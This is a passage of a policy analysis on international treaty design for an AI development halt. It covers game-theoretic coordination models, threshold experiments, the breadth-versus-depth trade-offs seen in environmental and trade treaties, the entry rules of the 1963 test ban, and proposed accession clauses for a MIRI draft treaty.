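The analysis so far has assumed that every bit of restraint does some good. The incentives change if a single unrestrained developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Suppose that a state loses 10 by holding back and 100 in a catastrophe, and that any capable state that goes ahead will cause one. If all the others hold back, a state that goes ahead avoids losing 10 but loses 100, so full membership is self-enforcing. A race is also self-enforcing, because if another state is going ahead anyway, a state that holds back loses 10 without preventing the catastrophe.

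Game theorists call this a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Here, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 10% chance that all the others will. If each of them is 95% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, that chance is 95% with one other capable state, 63% with nine and just under 10% with 45. A treaty among a few capable states therefore requires much less trust than a later one among dozens, which is a reason to act before better training methods make more states capable. States that could not cause the disaster don't affect the calculation.

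Barrett added to the basic model a catastrophe in which every state suffers a loss *X* if their total effort falls short of a threshold. With 20 states, *b* = *c* = 1 and a threshold of 600, each state's share is 30. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group once *X* reaches 50. Once *X* reaches 420.5, each state also wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs. A treaty then only has to coordinate their efforts, and all of them join. When *X* is between 50 and 420.5, every state would prefer to avoid the catastrophe, but no treaty that achieves this is stable.

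These results still hold when the size of the loss is uncertain, because states can base their decisions on the average loss. Uncertainty about the threshold matters far more. If the threshold could be anywhere between 590 and 610, the loss needed to justify complete safety for the group rises only from 50 to 55, but the loss needed to make each state do its share rises from 421 to 8,703. A state that does slightly too little would make the disaster certain if the threshold were known, but when the threshold is uncertain, it keeps what it saves and makes the disaster only slightly more likely.

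### Testing the threshold in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this prediction on 400 students in Magdeburg, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost a further sum. Before buying chips, the players made two nonbinding announcements, a target for the group and a personal pledge. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game.

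| Chips needed | Loss to each player | Average chips bought | Result in ten groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 avoided the loss |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 avoided the loss |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | None avoided it |

With a known threshold, two groups failed, each because one of its ten players bought far fewer chips than promised. No one else among the 200 players did this, and 98% bought at least what they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, between 75% and 82% of players bought less than their pledge.

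Talking beforehand seems to matter. Barrett describes an earlier game by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six had to raise a known sum without communicating, and only five of the ten groups succeeded. That game differed in other ways too, so the comparison is rough.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Contributing the last chip costs a player €0.95 after subtracting the €0.05 it returns. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *w* chips wide, that chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Contributing it is worthwhile only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips.

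The results cover 500 students, again in groups of ten. With a range of 145 to 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those 200 players. The stakes were small and all the players were in identical positions, but behaviour changed where the theory had predicted, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

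Nobody knows what level of AI capability or training compute would be dangerous, and the compute limits in published proposals differ by a factor of 10,000. A treaty can set its limit below the whole range of uncertainty, as the MIRI draft tries to do by banning even some training runs smaller than those behind existing models. States would then be tempted to go a little over the limit, because each small step would benefit the state taking it and add little risk. But in Barrett's model, coordination is possible even with an uncertain threshold if the loss from crossing it, *X*, is large enough, and *X* is enormous for a government that expects human extinction. An uncertain threshold also produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

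### Models of an AI race

Most models built for AI include two states. They can help predict whether the United States and China would stop, but not how many other states would follow.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the dangers of a race to superintelligence make it a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. They rank mutual restraint best for each state, then racing alone, then both racing, and restraint alone worst. A government that preferred racing alone to mutual restraint would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

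Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where the change happens. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and catastrophe costs both states *C*. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

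- If *C* is below 0.76, both race.
- If *C* is between 0.76 and 2.16, each pauses if the other does and races if the other races.
- If *C* is above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does.

A capability gap makes it harder to keep the trailing state in an agreement. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, then the leader pauses and the trailing state races when *C* is between 0.70 and 1.57. At present, the trailing state would be China.

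In this model one state always wins, even if both pause, so a pause is closer to slow and careful development than to the decades-long halt that MIRI wants. A long halt would also postpone the prize, so governments would have to fear catastrophe more to accept one than to accept the pause modelled here. Roussel and colleagues leave larger groups of states to future work, but expect that having more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

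*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that states race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off overall, and that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) has a similar model for any number of developers, and its formulas show how this can happen. If AGI is worth *V* and is safe with probability *π*, the leader gets (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and the follower gets *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*, where *S* is the follower's share, *D* the damage from a disaster and *I* the cost of investing. Both payoffs subtract the same expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, so even an enormous *D* gives a developer no reason to follow rather than lead.

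The models differ on what restraint achieves. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful winner removes the danger, whereas in the pre-emption models, a developer that holds back only lets a rival build the same dangerous system. A treaty could add the option of nobody building it, but only if each side can check that the other has stopped.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that makes verifiable reports on how the chip is used. Blocs that distrust each other could each supply one processor, and the chip would lock if the processors gave different results. This would be easiest with two blocs. Other states could rely on the same chips as long as they trusted the two blocs not to collude, so a system designed by two founders could later serve many more members.

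### Which model fits AI

The prisoner's dilemma is the right model for a government that sees AI mainly as a race for advantage. A club of rivals may then fail to attract even three members, since one state's restraint makes another's lead more valuable. A club of allies with benefits that outsiders lack is more plausible, and Amodei's coalition is based on this reasoning.

If the leading governments were all convinced that any unrestrained developer could end humanity, the coordination game would be a much better model. No capable state would need an inducement to join, and the founders could put their effort into verification. Scher and colleagues designed their proposal for roughly this case. Their Executive Council needs consensus for any proactive decision, so the United States and China could each veto one. That veto does little harm when either country could end the halt anyway by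 withdrawing.

The situation in late 2026 looks more like a disagreement about which game the states are playing. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls. If one government puts *C* at 1.5 and the other puts it at 0.5 in Roussel and colleagues' evenly matched case, the second races whatever happens. The first would pause if the other were willing to, but since it isn't, the first races too. Signatures from a hundred states without frontier capability would not change either decision.

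Evidence that raised the second government's estimate above 0.76 would change both. Compensation might also work, because the government that fears AI more gains more from an agreement and can offer the other something in return for joining. If that government were the United States, it could offer China access to advanced chips for uses that the treaty allows and inspectors can monitor.

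## Choosing how strict to be before widening

Economists' coalition models assume that members agree on their joint effort without dispute. Real negotiators have to agree on a text, and a reluctant government can hold out for a weaker one. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, quote the well-known example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean. The states reached consensus by dropping every meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased.

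Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between participation and depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argued that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper than those that start with many. On this view, the most committed states should write strict rules first and admit others as each becomes willing to meet them. The European Union and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries, both expect applicants to accept the existing rules.

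### How the order of entry changes the rules

Suppose five states would accept rules up to strictness levels of 10, 9, 6, 3 and 1, and each would rather stay out than accept stricter ones. If every founder has to consent to the text, the rules can be no stricter than the least willing founder will accept.

| Founders (by limit) | Level they agree on | Total restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 9 | 9 | 18 |
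| 10, 9 and 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 10, 9, 6 and 3 | 3 | 12 |
| All five | 1 | 5 |

A state that arrives after the first two have agreed on 9 can't reopen the text, so it can only choose between joining at 9 and staying out. If a state loses 1 for each step beyond its limit, the state with a limit of 6 will join once membership brings it a benefit of at least 3 that outsiders can't get. The other two need benefits of 6 and 8. If the loss rises with the square of the excess, the three need 9, 36 and 64. If all five joined at 9, total restraint would be 45, nine times what they would have agreed on together, so the founders have a good reason to provide some of these benefits.

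The level will stay at 9 only if the newcomers can't lower it. Suppose each member votes for the level nearest its own limit and a simple majority can change the text. When the third state joins, the two founders can outvote it, and the fourth state's entry only produces a tie. Once the fifth joins, the three newcomers can lower the level from 9 to 6, the level all five would have chosen if they had founded the treaty together under majority voting.

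A two-thirds rule, which Downs and colleagues assumed in their model, prevents this because lowering the level would take four of the five votes. If the five states had founded the treaty together under the same rule, they would have reached only level 3, the highest that four of them accept. The two cases differ only in the order of entry.

Consensus protects the founders even better, since either of them can block any loosening. But it also lets any newcomer block tightening, which is a serious problem for a limit on training compute. A fixed limit permits more capable models each year as training methods improve, so a government that wanted looser rules would only have to refuse to update them.

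The MIRI draft deals with this by keeping newcomers out of the decision. Amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council, which can ignore other members' recommendations. A technical body could also change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would be in effect for 30 days unless the council objected.

### When members can have different obligations

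Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the trade-off comes from assuming identical obligations for everyone. Suppose two keen states and a reluctant one share a polluted lake. The reluctant state wants to pollute more itself but doesn't want the others to, so the keen states gain nothing by raising their own limits to please it. A treaty can make all three better off by giving the keen states low limits and the reluctant state a higher one that is still below its present level. In the five-state example, separate obligations of 10, 9, 6, 3 and 1 add up to 29, more than any row of the table.

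In Gilligan's model, a reluctant member can even make the others do more. Without a treaty, four states each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth emits 2. One of the four proposes a treaty, and the rest accept or reject it.

| | All five join | The fifth stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other three keen states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
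| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The three keen states that didn't write the proposal cut much more when the fifth joins, because its reduction makes larger cuts worthwhile for them. But the fifth state would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts. It joins only because the model requires every invited state to accept before any treaty takes effect, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. As with a minimum-participation rule, the threat to drop the treaty is believable only when the others can't do without the missing state.

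Gilligan also expects the trade-off to return where members must share a single policy, such as the money supply in a monetary union. A ban on dangerous training runs is close to this case. If one capable member may train at 10^26 FLOP, holding the others to 10^24 protects nobody, because the loosest limit determines the danger. Members can follow the same limit but have different obligations in other parts of an AI treaty, such as who pays for it. MIRI notes that monitoring costs most at the start, when there are many non-parties to watch and few members to share the work, and that this could deter small countries in particular. It suggests that the founding powers do much of the early monitoring and that richer members give poorer ones financial and technical help.

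### The record of environmental and trade treaties

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets or monitoring. They related these features to the number of ratifications by 2006 using a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. They controlled for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

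| Feature | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance to developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Targets seem to deter states from ratifying, while monitoring and enforcement don't. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments needn't always weaken a global treaty to attract members. The estimates are imprecise, however. The margin of error for targets runs from a 4% to a 49% reduction in ratifications, and the data don't rule out a reduction of a fifth from monitoring or enforcement. Bernauer and colleagues also concede that many of these provisions may be too weak to worry anyone. Inspectors living in a country's data centres would be much more intrusive than most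 environmental reporting.

The figure for assistance to developing countries is too large to take at face value. Negotiators are most likely to offer such aid when they need nearly every country to join, so the aim of wide membership probably explains some of the aid and some of the ratifications.

Other studies mostly agree that strict obligations deter states from joining. In 2016 Spilker and Koubi examined 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000 and found that "hard" treaties were less likely to be ratified. Countries that require a legislative supermajority were also less likely to ratify, which is discouraging for any AI treaty that needs two thirds of the US Senate. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, reports that financial assistance raises participation in several studies. It also describes a contrary result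 from Leinaweaver, who found in a sample of 55 agreements that precise targets attracted more ratifications, perhaps because they made the commitment more credible.

All these studies share a problem because states choose which treaties to write. If governments know that a strict text would fail, they write a weaker one or none, and the strict text never enters the data. The strict treaties that do exist are probably those whose subject made strictness acceptable. Comparing them with weak treaties therefore provides little evidence of what would happen if drafters made a given treaty stricter. Bernauer and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate how much targets deter states. They argue that the bias can't be overwhelming, because ratifications range from 1 to 180, whereas treaties written to suit everybody would all attract similar numbers. But that range could equally arise because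 negotiators often misjudge what their parliaments will accept, or because they never expected some treaties to interest many countries.

A count of ratifications also gives Luxembourg the same weight as China. A frontier AI treaty with 150 members could fail because one state stayed out, and these data don't show how strictness affects whether the one or two states that matter most will join.

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, instead measured depth by how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) or its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1948, when the GATT had ten members, membership was associated with about 20% more trade. By about 1964, with 60 members, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect also faded as its membership grew. Bearce and colleagues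 attribute the decline to decision-making by consensus, which under the GATT let a country that had lost a dispute block the ruling against it.

This is better evidence on sequential admission than a count of ratifications, because it follows the same institutions as they grow, but it is still far from conclusive. Under another standard estimation method, the GATT has no measurable effect at any size, though the WTO result holds. Membership also rose almost every year, so other gradual changes could have produced the same pattern, such as the GATT's members making the easiest tariff cuts first. Growth also doesn't always prevent stricter rules. The WTO began with about 100 members and much deeper obligations than the GATT, after the United States and the European Community used their power to force an end to the negotiations.

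### Starting with two states or with a weak text for all

MIRI's path to a halt starts with few members, but it doesn't start strict. Scher and colleagues set out six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification.
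2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. Other countries start reporting voluntarily, using the same formats.
3. The two lead negotiations on the training ban and the other limits, and test ways to check how chips are used. More countries make commitments.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
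5. Members use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it, using the solutions they have found.

The two governments' standing dialogue and planned incident channel cover a small part of the first two stages.

The advice to begin with the most committed states needs changing for AI, because most of those states, such as the ones behind the September 2026 call, have little frontier AI development to restrain. Suppose the two states with frontier capability are those with limits of 9 and 3 in the example. A club set at 9 would be nearly useless without the second state. The founders have to include both, so the level can't exceed 3 unless someone compensates the second state or changes its government's mind about the danger. MIRI's early stages make sense as an attempt to change minds, since better verification and shared information might raise the level each side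 will accept.

The main alternative is to begin with a weak text that nearly every state can sign and add limits later. The ozone treaties did this. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no reduction targets, but the Montreal Protocol did, and it was in force by 1989. The climate convention of 1992 took much longer to produce limits, as the Kyoto Protocol's targets came into force only in 2005. By Bernauer and colleagues' count, 170 states had ratified the climate convention by 2006, and 109 had ratified the protocol. The weakness of the first text matters less than the fact that each later protocol bound only the states that ratified it, so a reluctant state could stay out of the limits without stopping the others from adopting them.

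There is also a theoretical case for starting broad. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a public good that builds up over time, such as climate protection. In the model, broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave every state better off than narrow, deep, long-lived ones, and a coalition that starts small can still become large. This result suits AI work in which each contribution adds something, such as reporting incidents or sharing test results, but not a halt, because small contributions from many states don't add up to safety.

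The choice also depends on how much time is available. If the founders of a halt have two to six years to bring in nearly everyone, the pace of the ozone agreements might be fast enough, but that of the climate agreements would be far too slow. States can pursue a small, strict treaty and a universal agreement at the same time, as long as the universal text doesn't require everyone's consent before a smaller group adopts stricter limits. A universal agreement on reporting could even prepare states to join the strict treaty, because they would already have counted their chips and data centres.

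### When strict rules keep outsiders out

Many countries could become less willing to join an AI treaty as they wait, whereas sequential admission relies on them becoming more willing. A country with no large data centre gives up little by joining on the first day. If it stays out for three years and builds several, it will have companies that depend on them and far more chips to place under inspection. In the example, its limit might fall from 6 to 3, which would double the benefit it needs to join at 9. The founders should therefore bring in the countries most likely to build large data centres while their programmes are still small, even if other countries are keener to join.

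A uniform limit can also burden latecomers more than founders. Several existing American and Chinese models exceed the MIRI draft's training limit, so a country without such a model would be promising not to build what the founders already have. In return, the draft would preserve access to current AI applications that are safe and let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. This seems fair to a country that mainly wants the applications, but it does little for one that wants to avoid depending on Washington and Beijing.

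The rules on changing and leaving the treaty further increase the benefit a state needs before it will join. A state that joins under the MIRI draft accepts whatever the council later decides. To leave, it must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. These terms go beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties. They want leaving to be difficult because one state's exit could restart the race, but a government that expects a difficult exit will be more careful about joining. A state with a limit of 6 needs a benefit of 3 to join at 9, but it needs 6 if it expects the founders to move to 12 later and can't realistically leave. The founders could reduce the worry about later changes without loosening the treaty's limit by publishing in advance how that limit will fall as training methods improve.

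## Writing the entry clause

Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), lets a state join a treaty by accession only if the treaty provides for it, if there is other evidence that the negotiating states agreed to it, or if all the parties agree to it later. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, and China is a party.

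When a treaty has no entry clause, a newcomer usually needs the consent of every party, which gets harder to obtain as the treaty grows. The third state to join needs two consents and the hundredth needs 99, and any of those governments can refuse for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles covers signature, ratification, accession or entry into force. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an illustration and leave many details for later, so they may not have got to these provisions. One founder could argue that a coalition aiming at global membership must have intended open entry, but another that wanted to keep a state out could reply that the draft has no accession clause. The omission also affects deadlines. Members have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to move their chips into declared facilities, so a state that joined in the third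 year would have missed the deadline before it became a member.

### How existing treaties word it

Article 10 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets NATO members "by unanimous agreement, invite any other European State" that can contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. Article XII of the World Trade Organization's founding agreement lets any state, or any customs territory that runs its own trade policy, join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", and the CPTPP has a similar clause. Article 49 of the EU treaty lets any European state apply for membership if it respects the Union's values.

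| Treaty | Who can block an applicant | Time from application to membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NATO | Any member | Finland 11 months, Sweden 22 months |
| WTO | In practice, any member | Kyrgyzstan nearly 3 years, China 15, Russia 19 |
| EU | Any member, or the European Parliament | Finland nearly 3 years, Croatia 10; Turkey applied in 1987 and is still outside |
| CPTPP | Any member | United Kingdom nearly 4 years |
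| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nobody | None |

The WTO, the EU and the CPTPP formally make entry conditional. But existing members judge whether an applicant has met the conditions, and any one of them can block entry, so applicants face a veto as well as the conditions. The WTO's rules require only a two-thirds majority, but its members seek consensus. Georgia, which had joined in 2000, held up Russia's entry after the two countries' 2008 war until Switzerland brokered a deal on monitoring their border trade.

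North Macedonia's experience shows that delays in admission may have little to do with the entry conditions. Greece blocked its invitation to NATO in 2008 because of a dispute over the country's name. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken an earlier promise not to do this, but the country still wasn't admitted. It changed its name in 2019 and joined NATO the next year. France and then Bulgaria later held up its EU membership talks.

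Entry at this pace would be too slow for a halt that has between two and six years to bring in nearly every country. Negotiated terms let members ask more of a difficult applicant, as the WTO's members did of China. But a country that could build frontier AI would remain outside the treaty while it negotiated, even if that took fifteen years.

### The test ban of 1963

Three states negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any state could join it. It followed eight years of failed talks on a more ambitious treaty, which would have banned all tests and set up an international organisation to police the ban. Schwelb (1964), in *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law*, describes the entry rule that the United States and Britain wanted for the more ambitious treaty. In 1960 they proposed that a commission review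 applications from any "state or authority", a phrase chosen to include governments that some countries didn't recognise. The Soviet Union called this "reactionary" and wanted to admit any state that took on the obligations. The Western side dropped the word "authority" in 1961, but still held that no state should have an automatic right to join.

The two sides also disagreed about inspections. Moscow would permit two or three at most and Washington wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew that offer. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing and agreed to a narrower ban without inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear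 Test Ban Treaty*, this was possible because the ban left out underground tests, and other countries could detect the remaining kinds of explosion from outside. The three delegations initialled the text on 25 July.

The lack of inspections is probably also why the West stopped insisting on a review of applicants. A hostile member no longer had an organisation to obstruct, and joining brought no material benefit that a dishonest government might want. An AI treaty would be closer to the version that failed. It would need inspectors, because nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing, and membership would bring access to chips.

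The choice of founders mattered too. The Soviet draft named France as an original signatory, but Khrushchev agreed to remove France once Harriman accepted that it should join later. Under the final text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, the treaty took effect when all the "Original Parties" had ratified it. France never signed, so including it among them would have kept the treaty from ever taking effect.

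### Who counted as a state

Article III opened the treaty to "all States" and let latecomers accede "at any time". At the time, most UN conventions were open only to members of the UN or its agencies and a few others. The Antarctic Treaty was open to any UN member, but existing parties could veto other states. The wider wording of Article III raised the question of who counted as a state, because Washington did not recognise East Germany or the communist government in Beijing, and Moscow did not recognise Chiang Kai-shek's government in Taiwan, which still held China's seat at the UN.

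The problem nearly delayed the treaty on the last day of negotiations. The US State Department's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* reports that Harriman had sent the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, a letter proposing a procedure for such cases. Gromyko wrote back rejecting any ratification by Chiang. Harriman said this reply would make his position in the Senate impossible, because Chiang had strong support there. The two men then withdrew their letters. Hailsham pointed out that a government whose ratification was valid would also get a vote on amendments. He suggested that unrecognised governments could declare themselves bound without becoming parties.

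They settled on an oral understanding. The Soviet Union would refuse Chiang's ratification but would not publicly dispute an American decision to accept it, and the United States could do the same with governments it didn't recognise. The US State Department's *Telegram 347 from Moscow, July 26* records that Harriman telephoned Washington and got clearance.

The treaty made this workable by naming three depositaries, the governments that receive and keep the documents by which states join. A government could sign in whichever capital recognised it. Schwelb counted 105 governments that signed after the founders, 80 of them in all three capitals. Thirteen, including Taiwan and South Vietnam, signed only in Washington. East Germany signed only in Moscow, and Britain refused to accept the Soviet notice of the signing, according to The Press's *Test-Ban Signing* (1963).

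This has a legal weakness. Schwelb cites the lawyer Georg Schwarzenberger's objection that a depositary can't deny that a government represents a state and also claim that the treaty binds that government. The objection seems logical, but no depositary ever had to enforce the treaty against such a government. An AI treaty with inspections and penalties would be more likely to require such enforcement.

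### What the open door achieved

Other states began signing on 8 August, three days after the founders. When the treaty took effect on 10 October, 108 governments had signed, including 101 of the UN's 111 members. Only 28 of the 105 later signatories had ratified by late February 1964, but this didn't delay the treaty, because it needed only the founders' ratifications to take effect. The NUS Centre for International Law listed 125 parties in May 2026, so most of the states that ever joined had signed within ten weeks.

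Early entry also bound some countries before they had anything to test. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* shows that India ratified in London on the day the treaty took effect. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, was underground. This is only weak evidence that the treaty restrained India, because underground tests are also easier to keep secret, and North Korea, which never joined, has also tested only underground.

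The founders kept control of the text. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three founders, both to pass and to be ratified. It then binds every party. In 1988 six countries, among them Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a history on atomicarchive.com, enough parties backed the request to force a conference. The conference met in January 1991, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and the proposal failed.

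Opening the treaty to all states could not bring in a state that wanted to keep testing. Harriman thought Khrushchev was seeking as many signatures as possible to isolate China. China was isolated, but it still tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later. France and China ignored the treaty for years (National Security Archive, 2003). Together they carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests after the treaty, until France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980. The three founders had carried out more than 400 before it, so the world still had far less fallout than if they had continued. A halt on superintelligence could not count on a partial success like this.

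### Bringing in Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest case for any entry clause that admits only states. A halt would require controlling TSMC's chips, but few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its own territory.

Scher and colleagues would copy the nuclear arrangement with Taiwan. Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, but most governments have since recognised Beijing as the government of China and don't treat Taiwan as a party. Inspections have still continued for more than 50 years, though the arrangement has also depended on American pressure. In 1988, the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a defector revealed secret weapons work.

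The test ban is a second precedent. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Taiwan ratified in May 1964, and the United States still regards the authorities there as bound. (UNODA's database gives the place as Moscow, which must be a mistake, since Gromyko had said he would refuse the document and Schwelb lists Taiwan as signing only in Washington.)

For chips, however, the MIRI text would need changes before either precedent could work:

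- Only parties may own or make AI chips that need supervision, and the presumption against sales to non-parties also covers chip-making machines. It would cut Taiwan off from the Dutch machines that TSMC depends on.
- The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. Taipei would be reluctant to give Beijing the details of its most important factories.
- The Executive Council may cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. China would therefore have a veto over a limit on Taiwan's main industry, while Taiwan had no vote.

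A side agreement could deal with all three. It could treat Taiwan as a member for trade in chips and machines, use inspectors from other countries, and limit their reports to the number of chips made and where each one went. It would have to take effect on the same day as the main treaty, since a gap of even a few months would leave most new AI chips untracked. Taiwan could also pass the limits into its own law, which would bind TSMC however other governments view Taiwan's status.

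The WTO went further and made Taiwan a full member. Because its entry clause covers customs territories as well as states, Taiwan could join in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". It had applied twelve years earlier but had to wait for China, which joined three weeks before it. An AI treaty could use similar words and admit any territory that controls its own chip production and exports. But Beijing has become less flexible since then, and has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Organization's annual assembly, even as an observer, since 2017. It would probably resist Taiwan's membership in a security treaty even harder, so Scher and colleagues' approach looks more achievable.

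### Three clauses for the MIRI draft

The gap in the MIRI draft could be filled in several ways. The shortest is open entry:

> Any State may accede to this Agreement at any time by depositing an instrument of accession with the United States or China. No State may make reservations.

Without the ban on reservations, the Vienna Convention would let a state exempt itself from particular provisions when it joins, as long as the exemption is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Two depositaries would help with governments that only one founder recognises. The United States recognises Kosovo but not Palestine, and China recognises Palestine but not Kosovo.

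An invitation clause, modelled on NATO's, would leave the choice to the founders:

> The Executive Council may, by consensus, invite any other State to accede to this Agreement. No State may make reservations.

A conditional clause would give the decision to the treaty's technical body and set it a deadline:

> Any State may accede once the Technical Body certifies that it has declared its chip clusters, admitted inspectors to them and enacted the penalties in Article IX. The Technical Body shall decide within 90 days of an application. Only a consensus of the Executive Council may overturn its decision. No State may make reservations.

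| Applicant | Open | Invitation | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willing small state | Joins at once | Waits for both superpowers | Joins within about 90 days |
| Capable rival | Gets the benefits before inspectors arrive | Can bargain for special terms | Must admit inspectors first |
| State that wants to obstruct | Gets in | Stays out, if the council sees its motive | Gets in, but under inspection |

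The invitation clause poses the greatest risk to a small state that wants to join. If Washington and Beijing were in a dispute, either could delay the state's entry to win a concession from the other, much as Turkey did with Sweden's NATO application. The conditional clause would require some paperwork, and the state might need help paying for inspections. A country with no cluster above the 16-chip limit would have to show that it had none, but customs records and a few visits should be enough.

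Open entry is most dangerous when the country joining is a capable rival. Suppose a country with 100,000 H100s joins and gets the same 120 days as the founders to declare its chips. By the earlier estimate, that is long enough for two training runs the size of Grok 4's. The training ban would apply from the first day, but inspectors might not yet know where the chips were. The country could also buy more chips during this time, because sales between members have a presumption of approval. Under the conditional clause, the inspectors come first. The invitation clause gives the founders a veto they could hardly use, since a rival they turned away would be free to build. The rival would know this and could demand a seat on the council.

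How much harm an obstructive member could do depends on its powers. In the MIRI draft, ordinary members can't block amendments, so admitting a hostile state would do fairly little harm. It could still cause trouble in the division that defines which research is restricted, since every member has a representative there and the draft doesn't set out how the division votes. It could also keep other members busy with complaints, because any member can raise a concern about another, which then has five days to reply.

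Another version of the draft would make open entry much riskier. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives each member a vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget. Any member can block an amendment to the main text by voting against it. With open entry, any government could join and block every amendment to that text. Conditions of entry wouldn't prevent this, because a state can admit inspectors and still vote no. The drafters would have to change the amendment rule or make new members wait some years for a vote.

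For a halt, the conditional clause is the best of the three. It would need one more change to the MIRI draft, which lets either superpower veto any decision of the technical body. The entry clause would have to clearly override that veto, or conditional entry would turn back into entry by invitation. Washington and Beijing might resist giving up control of admission, but the test ban's founders did so while keeping their veto over amendments.

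The conditional clause should also give each state 120 days from the day it joins to move its chips. Members should be allowed to sell chip-making machines to a new member only after it has passed inspections for some years. The draft already requires the council's consensus for such sales, because Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

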